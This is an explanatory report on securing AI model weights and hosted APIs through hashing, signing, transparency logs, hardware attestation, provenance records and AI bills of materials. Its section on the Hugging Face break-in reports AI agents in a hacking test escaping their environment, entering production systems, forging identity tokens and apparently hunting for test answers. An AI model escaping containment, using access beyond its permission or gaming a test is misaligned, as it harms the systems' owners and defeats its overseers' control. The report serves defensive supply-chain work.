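# Supply-chain security and provenance attestation for AI model weights and APIs

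## What has to be secured, and what each kind of evidence claims

An AI model consists of weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the code that runs them. An organisation can download the weights as files and run them itself, or it can use a hosted API (application programming interface), sending requests over a network to a company that runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. Either way, it depends on work that other people did and that it did not see. Supply-chain security means identifying those people and checking what they supplied. One of its main tools is provenance attestation, a signed statement of who made a file, from what inputs, and with what tools.

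Whether a model is delivered as files or as a service also affects who has to supply the safeguards. According to joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, a developer that keeps its weights private and sells access often adds its own filters and security monitoring. An open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and run, often comes as files alone, so whoever runs it may have to provide those controls.

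A hypothetical contractor summarises documents, some of them confidential, for a government client. It has chosen one open-weight model, which it uses in three places. The full weights run on a server in its own building. Staff who travel have a 4-bit quantised copy on their laptops, with the weights stored at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. When the server is busy, requests go to a hosted API through a gateway, an intermediary that passes them on to one or more model providers. Staff see the same model name in all three places, but the contractor has to find out whether they are getting the same model.

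### From training to the contractor's screen

Google, in announcing a software library for signing models, describes at least three stages in making an AI application. One team trains a large general-purpose model on large datasets, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), and a third builds the result into an application. These teams often belong to different companies and pass the model along through hubs, repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. The contractor's laptops depend on one more step, the conversion to 4 bits. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that a third party usually does this conversion, not the developer.

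Anyone who fine-tunes or converts a model receives one file and releases another. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore treats them as both a consumer and a producer, responsible for checking the file they receive and vouching for the one they release.

Attackers can compromise a model well before it is finished. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes research showing that an attacker could buy the expired web domain that hosted a public dataset and replace the data, so that the next team to download it would train on poisoned data. It also cites an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. The design it proposes addresses later attacks: interception on the way to or from a hub, a break-in at the hub, and changes to files already on the user's disk.

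An attacker may tamper with a model by changing its weights slightly or by planting a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Some file formats can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when the user loads the model.

For the contractor, the people in a position to do harm change from one point in the chain to the next.

| Point in the chain | Who can alter the model | Who can read the contractor's documents |
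|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning | The developer's staff, suppliers of training data, intruders in the training systems | Nobody; the documents are not there yet |
| Model hub | Whoever controls the publishing account, the hub's operator, intruders | Nobody |
| Conversion to 4 bits | The converter | Nobody |
| The contractor's server | Its administrators, intruders | The same people, and any outside service that receives the server's logs |
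| Staff laptops | The user, administrators, malware | The same people, and the maker of the application if it sends data home |
| Gateway | Its operator, by sending requests to a different model or editing the replies | Its operator |
| Hosted API | The host, by changing the weights or serving another model | The host and its subcontractors, unless the hardware shuts them out |

The gateway is easy to overlook because it never holds the weights. But the contractor's encrypted connection usually ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the host, so the gateway's operator can read every prompt.

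### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one weight among billions changes the hash, and if the algorithm is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The contractor can hash the file it downloaded and compare the result with the hash on the developer's website. A match shows only that the downloaded file is identical to the developer's, byte for byte, and only if the published hash reached the contractor unaltered, because an intruder who controls the hub page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. Since a model usually comes as a set of files, the developer lists them all in a manifest, with the hash of each.

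A signature lets the contractor detect files swapped by the intruder at the hub. The developer signs the manifest with a private key that it alone holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can still swap the files but cannot sign a new manifest in the developer's name, so the contractor's check fails. Signing formats manage keys differently, but the principle is the same in all of them. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved particular bytes, not what happened to those bytes earlier. CoSAI gives the example of a malicious insider who alters a model after training ends and before publication; a signature made at publication then covers the altered version. It advises signing as early as possible and again on release.

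Thieves steal keys and accounts, and no mathematical check can tell a thief's signature from the developer's own. A transparency log helps developers detect such theft. It is a public record of signatures to which its operator can add entries but should never change or remove them. Sigstore, a set of signing tools, runs a log called Rekor, and outside auditors can check that it only ever grows. If users' software accepts only signatures that appear in the log, a thief who takes over a developer's account and signs a doctored model has to leave an entry there. A developer that watches the log for its own name will then find a signature it never made.

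Google goes further and argues that the log rules out attacks that give one user a different file from everybody else. It would be safer to claim that the log lets people discover such attacks, which protects users only if someone checks it. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), an account by the security firm Trail of Bits of its work on a monitoring tool for Rekor, warns that an entry does not deserve trust merely because it is in the log.

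### Two things called attestation

With a bare signature, the signer and the checker have to agree in advance on what the signature means, such as "we made this" or "we tested this", because the file doesn't indicate which. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for software in general, describes attestations as more flexible because their meaning is written in the signed statement, and the signature shows only who made that statement.

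A provenance attestation is a statement of this sort about a file's origin. For example, the developer's training system might sign a record that the file with a given hash came from a run that finished on 3 May and used a given version of the training code and a list of datasets, each with its own hash. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes similar fields as training claims, along with the software environment, training settings and processor type. It separates these from release claims, which concern safe use and cover the file format, whether custom code comes with the model, the malware scan results and the network permissions the model needs. It is a position paper with an evaluation still to come, so it is better evidence of what such a record could contain than of how well one works in practice.

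The signature on a provenance attestation guarantees who wrote it, but the contractor must still decide whether to believe the writer. If a developer leaves an embarrassing dataset off the list, the signature will still verify. This limit is reflected in SLSA's scope, which excludes producers who set out to make malicious software. SLSA can help more when the producer is honest but its systems have been compromised. In the attack on SolarWinds, a software company, intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build. A signature added after such a build covers the malicious part too. To address this, SLSA's higher levels require a hardened build platform, which makes the record harder for an attacker to forge.

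Hardware attestation provides evidence about a machine. A chip computes a hash of the software loaded on the machine, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip protects. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier compares that evidence with reference values and a policy, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to any system not known to be in a good state.

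The contractor could apply the same rule to its hosted API if the host runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Before sending a document, the contractor's software would obtain the signed measurement and compare it with the hash of the serving software the contractor has approved. If the two didn't match, it would send nothing.

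Both kinds of evidence are called attestation, which causes enough confusion that SLSA warns readers not to mix up software attestations with "remote attestation", the usual technical name for the hardware kind. A provenance attestation describes a file's past, while hardware attestation describes what a machine loaded, and neither can replace the other. A model may have complete and accurate origin records while the host serves a different model without disclosing it. Hardware attestation can prove exactly which software the host loaded, but that software may be correctly running a model that somebody backdoored during training.

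### Four separate questions

When a supplier calls a model "verified", it may have established any one of four things: that the file is the published one, who made it and how, what is running now, or where the data goes.

The contractor can verify the published file on its own server without outside help by recomputing the hashes and checking them against the signed manifest. The copies on the laptops are harder to verify because the developer may never have published a 4-bit file. The converter can sign its copy, but as Liu and Tsai explain, that signature identifies the converter without tying the copy to the original weights. With the hosted API, the contractor has no file to hash.

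Even a perfect match does not establish a model's origin. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance joined by agencies from seven other countries, cautions that hashes and signatures verify integrity only against the source and miss any change made before publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) divides the question of origin into which model this is and how it has been modified since release. The contractor needs both answers if, for example, its client bars models from a particular developer, because a model with a new name may be derived from a barred one. This chain of derivation is called the model's lineage.

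Origin and behaviour also need separate evidence. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor. Conversely, the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, as quoted by Help Net Security, states that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The guidance recommends establishing provenance first, which seems right because a test result is of little use to a contractor that cannot identify the file it tested.

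The model running now can differ from the one the contractor checked on the day of download, because an administrator or an intruder may have replaced a file. CoSAI recommends repeating the check just before loading the model into memory. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards, takes up to 26 seconds. They worry that such delays push people to choose between efficiency and security. For the hosted API, the contractor has to rely on hardware attestation or try to infer from the answers which model produced them.

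A signature on the weights does not show where the data goes. The same genuine file can run on an isolated server or on one that copies each prompt to a logging company abroad. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to find out which AI vendors can access their data and how they use it, and to watch for vendors that may send, process or store data abroad. The contractor can monitor and restrict the data leaving its own server over the network (egress), but it cannot see where a document goes after it passes through the gateway.

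### Whose interests the security protects

Much of the literature on securing model weights is concerned instead with harm to the developer. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because a thief can exploit them directly, without making the large investments in data and computing that produced them. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that a developer can gather its weights on secured servers, whereas research know-how spreads through documents and conversations. The report builds on RAND's five security levels for weights, which let a developer match its defences to the capability of the attacker it expects.

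None of this helps our contractor much, because the developer of an open-weight model has already published the weights and there is no secret to steal. The danger is that the contractor has the wrong copy.

The two aims share some mechanisms, notably hardware attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants its model to run on devices it has sold without letting the buyers see inside the model. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device has proved its state. Here the developer is the relying party, and the customer is the one it doesn't trust. The roles are reversed when the contractor sends a confidential document to a hosted API, since the contractor is then the relying party and the host is untrusted. So when a supplier says it uses attested hardware, the contractor still has to ask who checks the evidence and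 what they release only after checking it.

Protecting weights against theft can also prevent users from verifying them. If a developer keeps its weights only on its own servers, they are harder to steal, but customers can't check them by computing a hash.

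## Signing model weights and checking the signature

The copy on the contractor's own server is the easiest to check, because the contractor has all the files and only needs something trustworthy to compare them with. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers a whole model, whatever its size or file format. The Sigstore project has a free tool, `model-signing`, that makes and checks these signatures.

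### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

A large model is a folder containing weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model works on. The weights are usually split into several files. In April 2025, Hugging Face recommended parts of around 20 GB and accepted no file over 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

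If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine configuration file from another, and every signature would still verify. Signing the model as one big package prevents this, but then a user who needs only one part has to download and check everything. OMS signs the manifest instead. It still needs a new signature after every small edit, which Red Hat cites as a drawback of a single package, because changing one configuration file changes the manifest. But the publisher doesn't have to repackage and redistribute the files that stayed the same.

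The signing tool goes through these steps:

1. It hashes every file in the folder, or every piece of a file if the publisher has chosen to divide the large ones. By default it skips the bookkeeping files of git, the version-control program.
2. It writes the path and hash of each file into the manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for supply-chain records, with a "subject" (the thing described) and a "predicate" (what the signer asserts about it).
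4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in an envelope, so that they travel as one file.
5. It wraps the envelope in a bundle with whatever a checker will need, such as a public key or a certificate. If the publisher uses Sigstore's signing service, the tool also records the event in the transparency log and adds proof of the entry.
6. It saves the bundle as a separate file, `model.sig` by default, and leaves the model's own files untouched.

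Descriptions of the third step differ. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) gives the subject as the list of files with their hashes, while *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by project contributor ralphbean, gives it as one root hash for the whole model. The root hash gives other people a short, exact name for the model, so a test report or licence statement can refer to what the developer signed.

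For the publisher, all of this takes one command:

```
model_signing sign ./model --signature model.sig
```

The predicate can hold more than file hashes. In future work, Maruseac and colleagues hope to add training data sources, the model version and the hardware used.

### Checking the bundle, and what a failure means

The contractor runs the matching command on the folder it downloaded:

```
model_signing verify ./model \
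  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "<WHO SHOULD HAVE SIGNED>" \
  --identity_provider "<WHERE THAT SIGNER LOGS IN>"
```

The tool first checks the signature and the signer, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. If the signer's name doesn't match, the signature is from an identity other than the expected one, whereas a hash mismatch means the files differ from those on the signed list.

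If an intruder alters the weights, builds a new manifest and signs it with an ordinary Google account, every file's hash will match the manifest and the signature will be valid. Verification will fail only because the signer's identity doesn't match the expected one. The contractor should then treat the model as coming from an unknown source, unless it finds that it mistyped the expected name or chose the wrong login provider. The tool has a default method for signing but none for verifying, because only the user can decide whose signature to accept.

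If the signer is right but a file has changed or is missing, the hash comparison fails. Red Hat demonstrates this with a small IBM Granite model by signing the folder, verifying it, deleting `config.json` and verifying it again. The tool then reports "Signature mismatch", which is a little misleading because the signature is fine and the folder has changed. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 made these messages more informative. A mismatch can also occur without an attack, because a git download can leave small placeholders in place of the large weight files. IBM therefore tells users to make sure they have fetched those files before verifying.

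An extra file also makes the check fail, since IBM's instructions require that nobody has added, removed or modified anything. This matters because some models come with their own program code, and a script added to the folder could do harm without changing the weights.

However, both the publisher and the checker can exempt files. An example in Sigstore's documentation leaves out `README.md`, and IBM's verify command ignores two git paths. Changing an exempted file doesn't make verification fail, so the contractor should treat the paths it ignores as unchecked. In December 2025, ralphbean (2025) proposed exempting attestation files by default, including any file ending in `.sig`, so that later users can add their own signed statements without breaking the developer's signature. That seems reasonable as long as the software that loads the model never reads those files as part of it.

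### Whose key signs

OMS specifies the signature format but lets the publisher decide how to manage keys. The main choices are Sigstore's "keyless" signing, certificates that an organisation issues to itself or buys, and bare keys.

Keyless signing uses a temporary key. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the key to that account. The certificate lasts only a few minutes, just long enough to sign one model. An automated training system can also sign under its own identity. On GitHub's build service, for example, that identity is the address of a particular workflow file on a particular branch, which is much more specific than a company's name. The signature can still be checked after the certificate expires because the bundle includes the log entry from the time of signing.

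*Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 of the tool, recommends keyless signing as the default for every training pipeline. One reason it gives is that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. Like Google's claim about the log, this is overstated, because an insider with the right login can still sign.

With certificates, the publisher keeps a longer-lived private key, and the customer checks the signature against a root certificate it already trusts. This suits large companies, which often already run a certificate authority. A bare key is simpler still, with no name or expiry date attached. Since the 1.1.0 release, the tool can also use keys held on dedicated security hardware through the PKCS #11 standard, so a thief needs access to the device and can't just copy a key file.

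| Method | What the checker must know beforehand | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless Sigstore | The signer's account or workflow, and the login provider | No long-lived key to steal; every signature leaves a public trace | Relies on the login provider and on Sigstore; somebody has to watch the log |
| Organisation's certificate | The organisation's root certificate | Fits existing company practice; can name the organisation | A stolen key stays useful until the certificate expires or the organisation revokes it; no public log entry |
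| Bare key | The public key itself | Simple; works on an isolated network | No name, expiry or log; after a theft the owner has to warn every user |

An organisation that wants short-lived certificates without a public record can run a private copy of Sigstore, but outsiders then cannot inspect the log.

The contractor cannot control how the developer signs. But after approving the model, it can sign the folder again with its own key and set its server to load only folders with this second signature. A bare key on a hardware device would be enough, since the same organisation signs and checks.

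### How long the hashing takes

Checking the signature takes almost no time, but hashing the weights is slower because the tool has to read every byte. Suppose the contractor's model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The weights then occupy 140 GB, and a computer that hashes 1 GB per second needs 140 seconds.

The actual speed depends on the hash function and the hardware. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL took 26 seconds in their slowest case, or about a quarter of a gigabyte per second if each parameter takes 4 bytes. At that rate, 140 GB would take over nine minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say a 100 GB model takes "several minutes" with SHA-256, a common hash function, on an ordinary processor.

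The time needed to check a model's weights hardly matters for a server that restarts once a week, but it matters more for a host that starts new machines whenever demand rises or a company that checks dozens of model variants a day. Two dozen models of 140 GB each would take 56 minutes to check at 1 GB per second.

Ordinary hashing is slow partly because the function mixes each block of data with the result from the block before, so it must process the blocks in order. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block independently, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This suits a graphics processor (GPU), which runs thousands of small calculations at once. Sentry also hashes the weights after they arrive in the GPU's memory, where the model will run.

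In most settings, the fastest of their designs ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The 269-fold speed-up was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. With SHA-256, the speed-up was much smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across their designs and models, because modern processors have special circuits for SHA-256. If a speed-up of 11 to 30 times held for the contractor's model, its 140 seconds would fall to about 5 to 13 seconds.

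That speedup may well not hold for the contractor's weights. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, on a card with 48 GB of memory, and the contractor's weights would need at least three such cards. The comparison also overstates the GPU's advantage, since Gan and Ghodsi measured against what they call "naive" signing, with one long sequential hash. OMS tools can already hash parts of a model in parallel. In an early benchmark, Sigstore split models into 1 GB pieces and hashed them this way on a machine with 48 virtual processors. If the contractor's weights come as seven files of 20 GB and the server hashes all seven at once, the hashing time falls from 140 seconds to 20, provided the disk can deliver 7 GB per second.

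Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, claim that GPU hashing adds less than a millisecond of delay per gigabyte. The claim deserves some suspicion because it would require hashing more than 1,000 GB per second, and the card that Gan and Ghodsi used can read its own memory at no more than 768 GB per second.

Their more persuasive argument is that a conventional check is insecure because the loader reads the files again after they are approved, so someone with access to the server can swap a file in between. Hashing the weights where they will run closes most of that gap. Spoczynski and Melara also want hardware to protect the check from tampering, but their table of capabilities lists this under future Intel technology. Sentry assumes that the user's machine performs the check honestly. Because it hashes the weights in memory, the contractor would still have to check the tokenizer and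 configuration files some other way.

Sentry can also authenticate training data. It uses a kind of hash that gives the same result whatever order the items arrive in, so it works even when the training program shuffles the data. The hash is complete only after the last batch, so a developer who trains and checks in the same pass discovers tampering only after the model has trained on the altered data.

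### Who signs, and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each model's page shows a "Signed" badge, and customers can download the signature and check it with the `model-signing` tool. NVIDIA sensibly recommends also checking the tool's hash when installing it, since a tampered tool could report any signature as valid.

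One of NVIDIA's examples is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA signed the copy, so the signature proves that NVIDIA published those files, but the customer has to trust that NVIDIA received the right ones from Meta.

IBM signs its Granite models with keyless Sigstore and tells users which IBM address to expect. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more ambitious arrangement tried by Google's security team and the model hub Kaggle. Authors upload a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it in the background under the author's account name, checks the signature and displays the result. The case study describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it isn't evidence that Kaggle signs everything it hosts. In April 2025, Red Hat still listed integration with Hugging Face as a hope for the future.

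Automatic signature checking is further behind than signing. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares checksums (hashes, used here to catch damaged downloads), but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that users have to check the signature separately. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates models on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, but an administrator has to install the add-on. Sigstore has also proposed building signing into the common machine-learning libraries, so that saving a model would also sign it.

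Ordinary loaders still accept unsigned models. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, selects it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for another model. For now, the contractor has to write these checks into its own procedures.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability escaped from the test environment. They entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which operates a major model hub, on 11 July and stayed until the company cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done inside its systems, and believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

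Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models. The company published a much longer reconstruction on 27 July. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

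Published findings so far indicate that the agents did not tamper with Hugging Face's software, although they gained the ability to do so. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) recounts that they obtained write access to source code through a compromised GitHub application and opened a pull request (a proposed change) to probe the build system. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published software packages and container images matched their expected hashes.

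That comparison of hashes covers only Hugging Face's own software. For the models it hosts, the July disclosure says only that the company found no evidence of tampering, which is weaker assurance than a hash comparison. The findings also come from the victim. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions that outside forensic specialists supported the company's work, but noze still listed independent confirmation as an open question after the longer report. There is no particular reason to disbelieve Hugging Face, which published far more detail than it had to, but a customer could not confirm the answer from the hub's own pages.

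An intruder at the hub could have replaced both a weights file and the hash listed beside it, so a match between them would not have ruled out tampering. The developer's signature is better evidence if the customer learned the developer's identity from a source other than the hub. A customer with a signed Granite model could have run IBM's command that weekend to check whether the weights had been altered, without contacting Hugging Face. For an unsigned model, the next best evidence is a manifest that the customer made and stored before 9 July.

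NVIDIA's procedure has a similar, small weakness. The certificate for checking NGC signatures comes from one of the NGC catalogue's own servers, so someone who controlled the whole catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. The contractor should therefore fetch the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through a separate channel, and keep it.

The break-in also suggests a risk in the Kaggle experiment, in which the hub confirms the author's identity and signs on the author's behalf. The agents at Hugging Face found a key for signing identity tokens, which systems use to recognise each other, and made valid tokens with it. An intruder with the equivalent key at a hub that signs for its authors might be able to sign models under anyone's name, and only authors who watched the log would notice.

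### What a valid signature leaves open

A bad model can still pass the contractor's check in several ways.

An attacker who takes over a signer's account may be able to sign malicious files. On 1 June 2026, an attacker who had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account inserted malicious code into two of the company's repositories. Within three hours, 32 software packages had gone out containing a program that stole passwords and keys. Every one had a valid provenance attestation, according to *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised*, a post based on an analysis by Wiz, a security firm. The attestations were valid because the genuine build system had signed them. The same thing could also happen to a model whose developer signs automatically on GitHub. Keyless signing removes the long-lived key that an attacker might copy, but it does little against an attacker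 who can start the genuine signing process.

The contractor may also be expecting the wrong signer. Anybody with a Google account can sign a model, and an address that resembles the developer's costs almost nothing. If the contractor copies the expected identity from the page where it found the model, whoever wrote that page decides which signer the check accepts. The contractor should take the identity from the developer's own documentation or from a contract, and write it into the checking script so that nobody has to judge a name by eye.

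An intruder could also pass off an old version of a model as a new one. Signatures stay valid indefinitely, which Sigstore presents as an advantage, and the verify command has no option for specifying a version. Suppose the developer releases a corrected model because the previous one leaked personal data from its training set. An intruder at the hub could put the old folder back under the new name with its original signature, and the check would succeed. To prevent this, the contractor can record the root hash of the release it approved and accept no other. With keyless signing, it can also check the time of the log entry, which would be earlier than the release it expects.

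Finally, the developer may have signed a harmful model in good faith. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so the signature also covers any backdoor or other fault introduced during those stages. Signing earlier, as CoSAI advises, would not protect against poisoned training data, because the harm is already in the weights when the developer first signs them.

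## Recording where a model came from, and testing a claim of origin

If the contractor's client bars a particular developer's models, the contractor has to find out which models its own was derived from, and it can't learn this from a signature on the finished files. CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, that model X has a certain hash, from a provenance claim, that someone made model X by a certain process from certain inputs. A supplier can sign either kind of claim. If nobody has signed a provenance claim, the contractor can still compare the model's weights with those of a suspected ancestor.

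### What a training record contains

Google (2023) proposed recording how a model was made in the existing SLSA format for software builds. A SLSA provenance record has four main parts: the output, with its hash; the parameters chosen for the run; the other inputs, such as code and data; and the builder, the platform that carried out the run.

Suppose a lab fine-tunes an open-weight model called Harbour-70B to summarise reports. For training examples, it sends several thousand reports to another company's model, Lantern, through a hosted API and keeps the summaries that come back. The resulting model, Brief-70B, has two ancestors, since it inherited its weights from Harbour and learned to imitate Lantern. A simplified record could look like this:

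```
output:
  name: Brief-70B
  root_hash: sha256:9f2c...
parameters:
  task: supervised fine-tuning
  passes_over_data: 2
  learning_rate: 0.00001
  random_seed: 41
inputs:
  - name: Harbour-70B             # starting weights
    root_hash: sha256:41ab...
  - name: report-summaries-v3     # training data
    hash: sha256:c07e...
    generated_by: Lantern 2, hosted API
    generated_by_hash: unknown
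  - name: training code
    commit: 7d1e...
builder:
  platform: Example Lab training cluster
  finished: 2026-05-03T19:40Z
signed_by: Example Lab training service
```

The lab can't give a hash for Lantern because it never had the files. The two `generated_by` lines are also additions to the usual software format. If the lab left them out, the contractor would have no reason to suspect that Lantern was involved.

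Harbour is easier to trace, because the contractor can use the root hash to look for Harbour's own record. That search is necessary because SLSA grades each file independently of its inputs, so Brief could have an excellent record and still descend from a file of unknown origin. Spoczynski and Melara list the parties who would each need to vouch for their own part, including dataset providers, base-model developers, fine-tuners and the services that compress models.

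The tools for making these records are less advanced than those for signing. In September 2025, CoSAI described signed provenance attestations as a goal for future releases of OpenSSF's model-signing library.

### Grading a record of a run that nobody can repeat

SLSA grades build records by how hard they would be to forge, currently from Level 1 to Level 3. At Level 1, a record exists, but the developer may have written it by hand. At Level 2, a hosted build platform produces and signs the record. At Level 3, the platform also isolates each run from the others and keeps the signing key where the run's own code cannot reach it. For a model, this would mean a malicious training script couldn't sign a false record of its own run.

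A high SLSA level doesn't guarantee that a model's provenance record lists every model and dataset it was built from. At Level 3, SLSA's format requires a complete list of the parameters a user can set, but only a best effort at listing other inputs. A buyer could therefore ask the lab to list the base model and datasets as parameters.

For some ordinary software, a sceptic can check the record by repeating the build. If the same source code and tools produce the same bytes, the signer's honesty no longer matters much. Training a model rarely allows this check, which Spoczynski and Melara attribute to random processes, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimisations. Fixing the random seed removes only some of the variation, because rounding can make a total depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 −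 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, not always in the same order, and each small difference carries over into the next training step.

A second run of Brief's training would therefore probably produce a different hash even if every line of the record were true, and it would cost about as much as the first. A merge is easier to check because it combines existing models by fixed arithmetic, such as averaging their weights. Anybody with the same parent models, recipe and software can repeat the merge and compare the result.

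For most training, then, the contractor has to decide whether to believe the signer. CoSAI accepts this and recommends that each buyer choose which signers to trust, then trust them less if they turn out to have made a false claim, though this works only if somebody discovers that the claim is false. Even a trustworthy lab can be wrong about its own data, so CoSAI goes too far in saying that buyers "can believe" an attestation once they trust the identity and the signature verifies.

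### Ingredient lists for AI systems

A training record covers one run, but an AI system usually contains several models along with ordinary software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's components, and an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) extends this list to models and datasets. The SLSA documentation compares an SBOM to a food ingredient label, and SLSA's rules to the hygiene standards that make the label credible.

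In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated their advice on what every software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats and advises buyers to accept any format in wide use. Both can describe AI components, since CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and datasets. For each component, CISA expects a name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components.

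CISA adds no fields for AI and refers readers to guidance it issued two months earlier with agencies from the other G7 countries and the European Commission. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 fields in seven groups, none of them mandatory.

| Group | Fields | What the contractor could learn about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the bill, when and with what tool; which components derive from others |
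| Whole system | 9 | Which models, databases and outside services the system uses |
| Models | 13 | Producers, version, hash, training methods, licence, ancestors |
| Datasets | 10 | Sources, collection methods, hash, licence; how anyone made synthetic data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | What software and hardware the system needs |
| Security | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, where to find known vulnerabilities |
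| Performance | 2 | Almost nothing; these fields cover measures such as robustness and uptime |

The G7 agencies put a model's ancestry in the model description, along with its capabilities and limitations, rather than in a separate field. Their examples of ancestry are models used for fine-tuning or distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs). If a supplier answers in prose, the contractor's software can't easily compare the answer with a list of barred developers. The producer and dependency fields would be more useful for this check. The producer field allows several entries, so Brief's could name both the lab and Harbour's developer, and the dependency field can record that one component derives largely from another. Lantern might appear only under dataset provenance, where the agencies ask how the supplier created any synthetic data but don't explicitly ask for the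 name of the model that generated it.

CISA also says that an SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. In Brief's case, "unknown" is a fair answer for Lantern's hash. A blank could mean that the lab doesn't know, prefers not to say, or forgot. The contractor should return any SBOM that leaves the ancestry fields blank, and CISA lets buyers treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

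The author's signature on an AI-BOM doesn't guarantee that the list is right, and CISA's minimum elements don't cover its accuracy or completeness. The law firm Foley warns manufacturers that a vendor's word alone may not be enough for a lawsuit or a forensic investigation. It suggests that contracts require a new AI-BOM whenever the vendor retrains the model or changes important datasets. If the vendor can't disclose a detail directly, Foley recommends escrow, an outside security review or disclosure under stricter confidentiality terms.

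None of these lists is settled yet. Foley calls AI-BOM standards "nascent", and in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the G7 document to change as the technology does.

### A proposal to chain the records together

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. Internet-Drafts last at most six months, and this one expires on 2 October 2026. According to their boilerplate, they should be cited only as "work in progress".

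The proposed chain has up to five records, covering the training data, the weights, the quantised copy (if there is one), the deployment and the individual output. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so an auditor can start from an output and work backwards, checking one signature at a time.

The developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, the same structure that Sentry uses for weights. The developer can then prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, the proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. However, such a proof can't show that a document was absent, which is a serious gap for a client who wants to know that a lab did not train on the client's confidential files.

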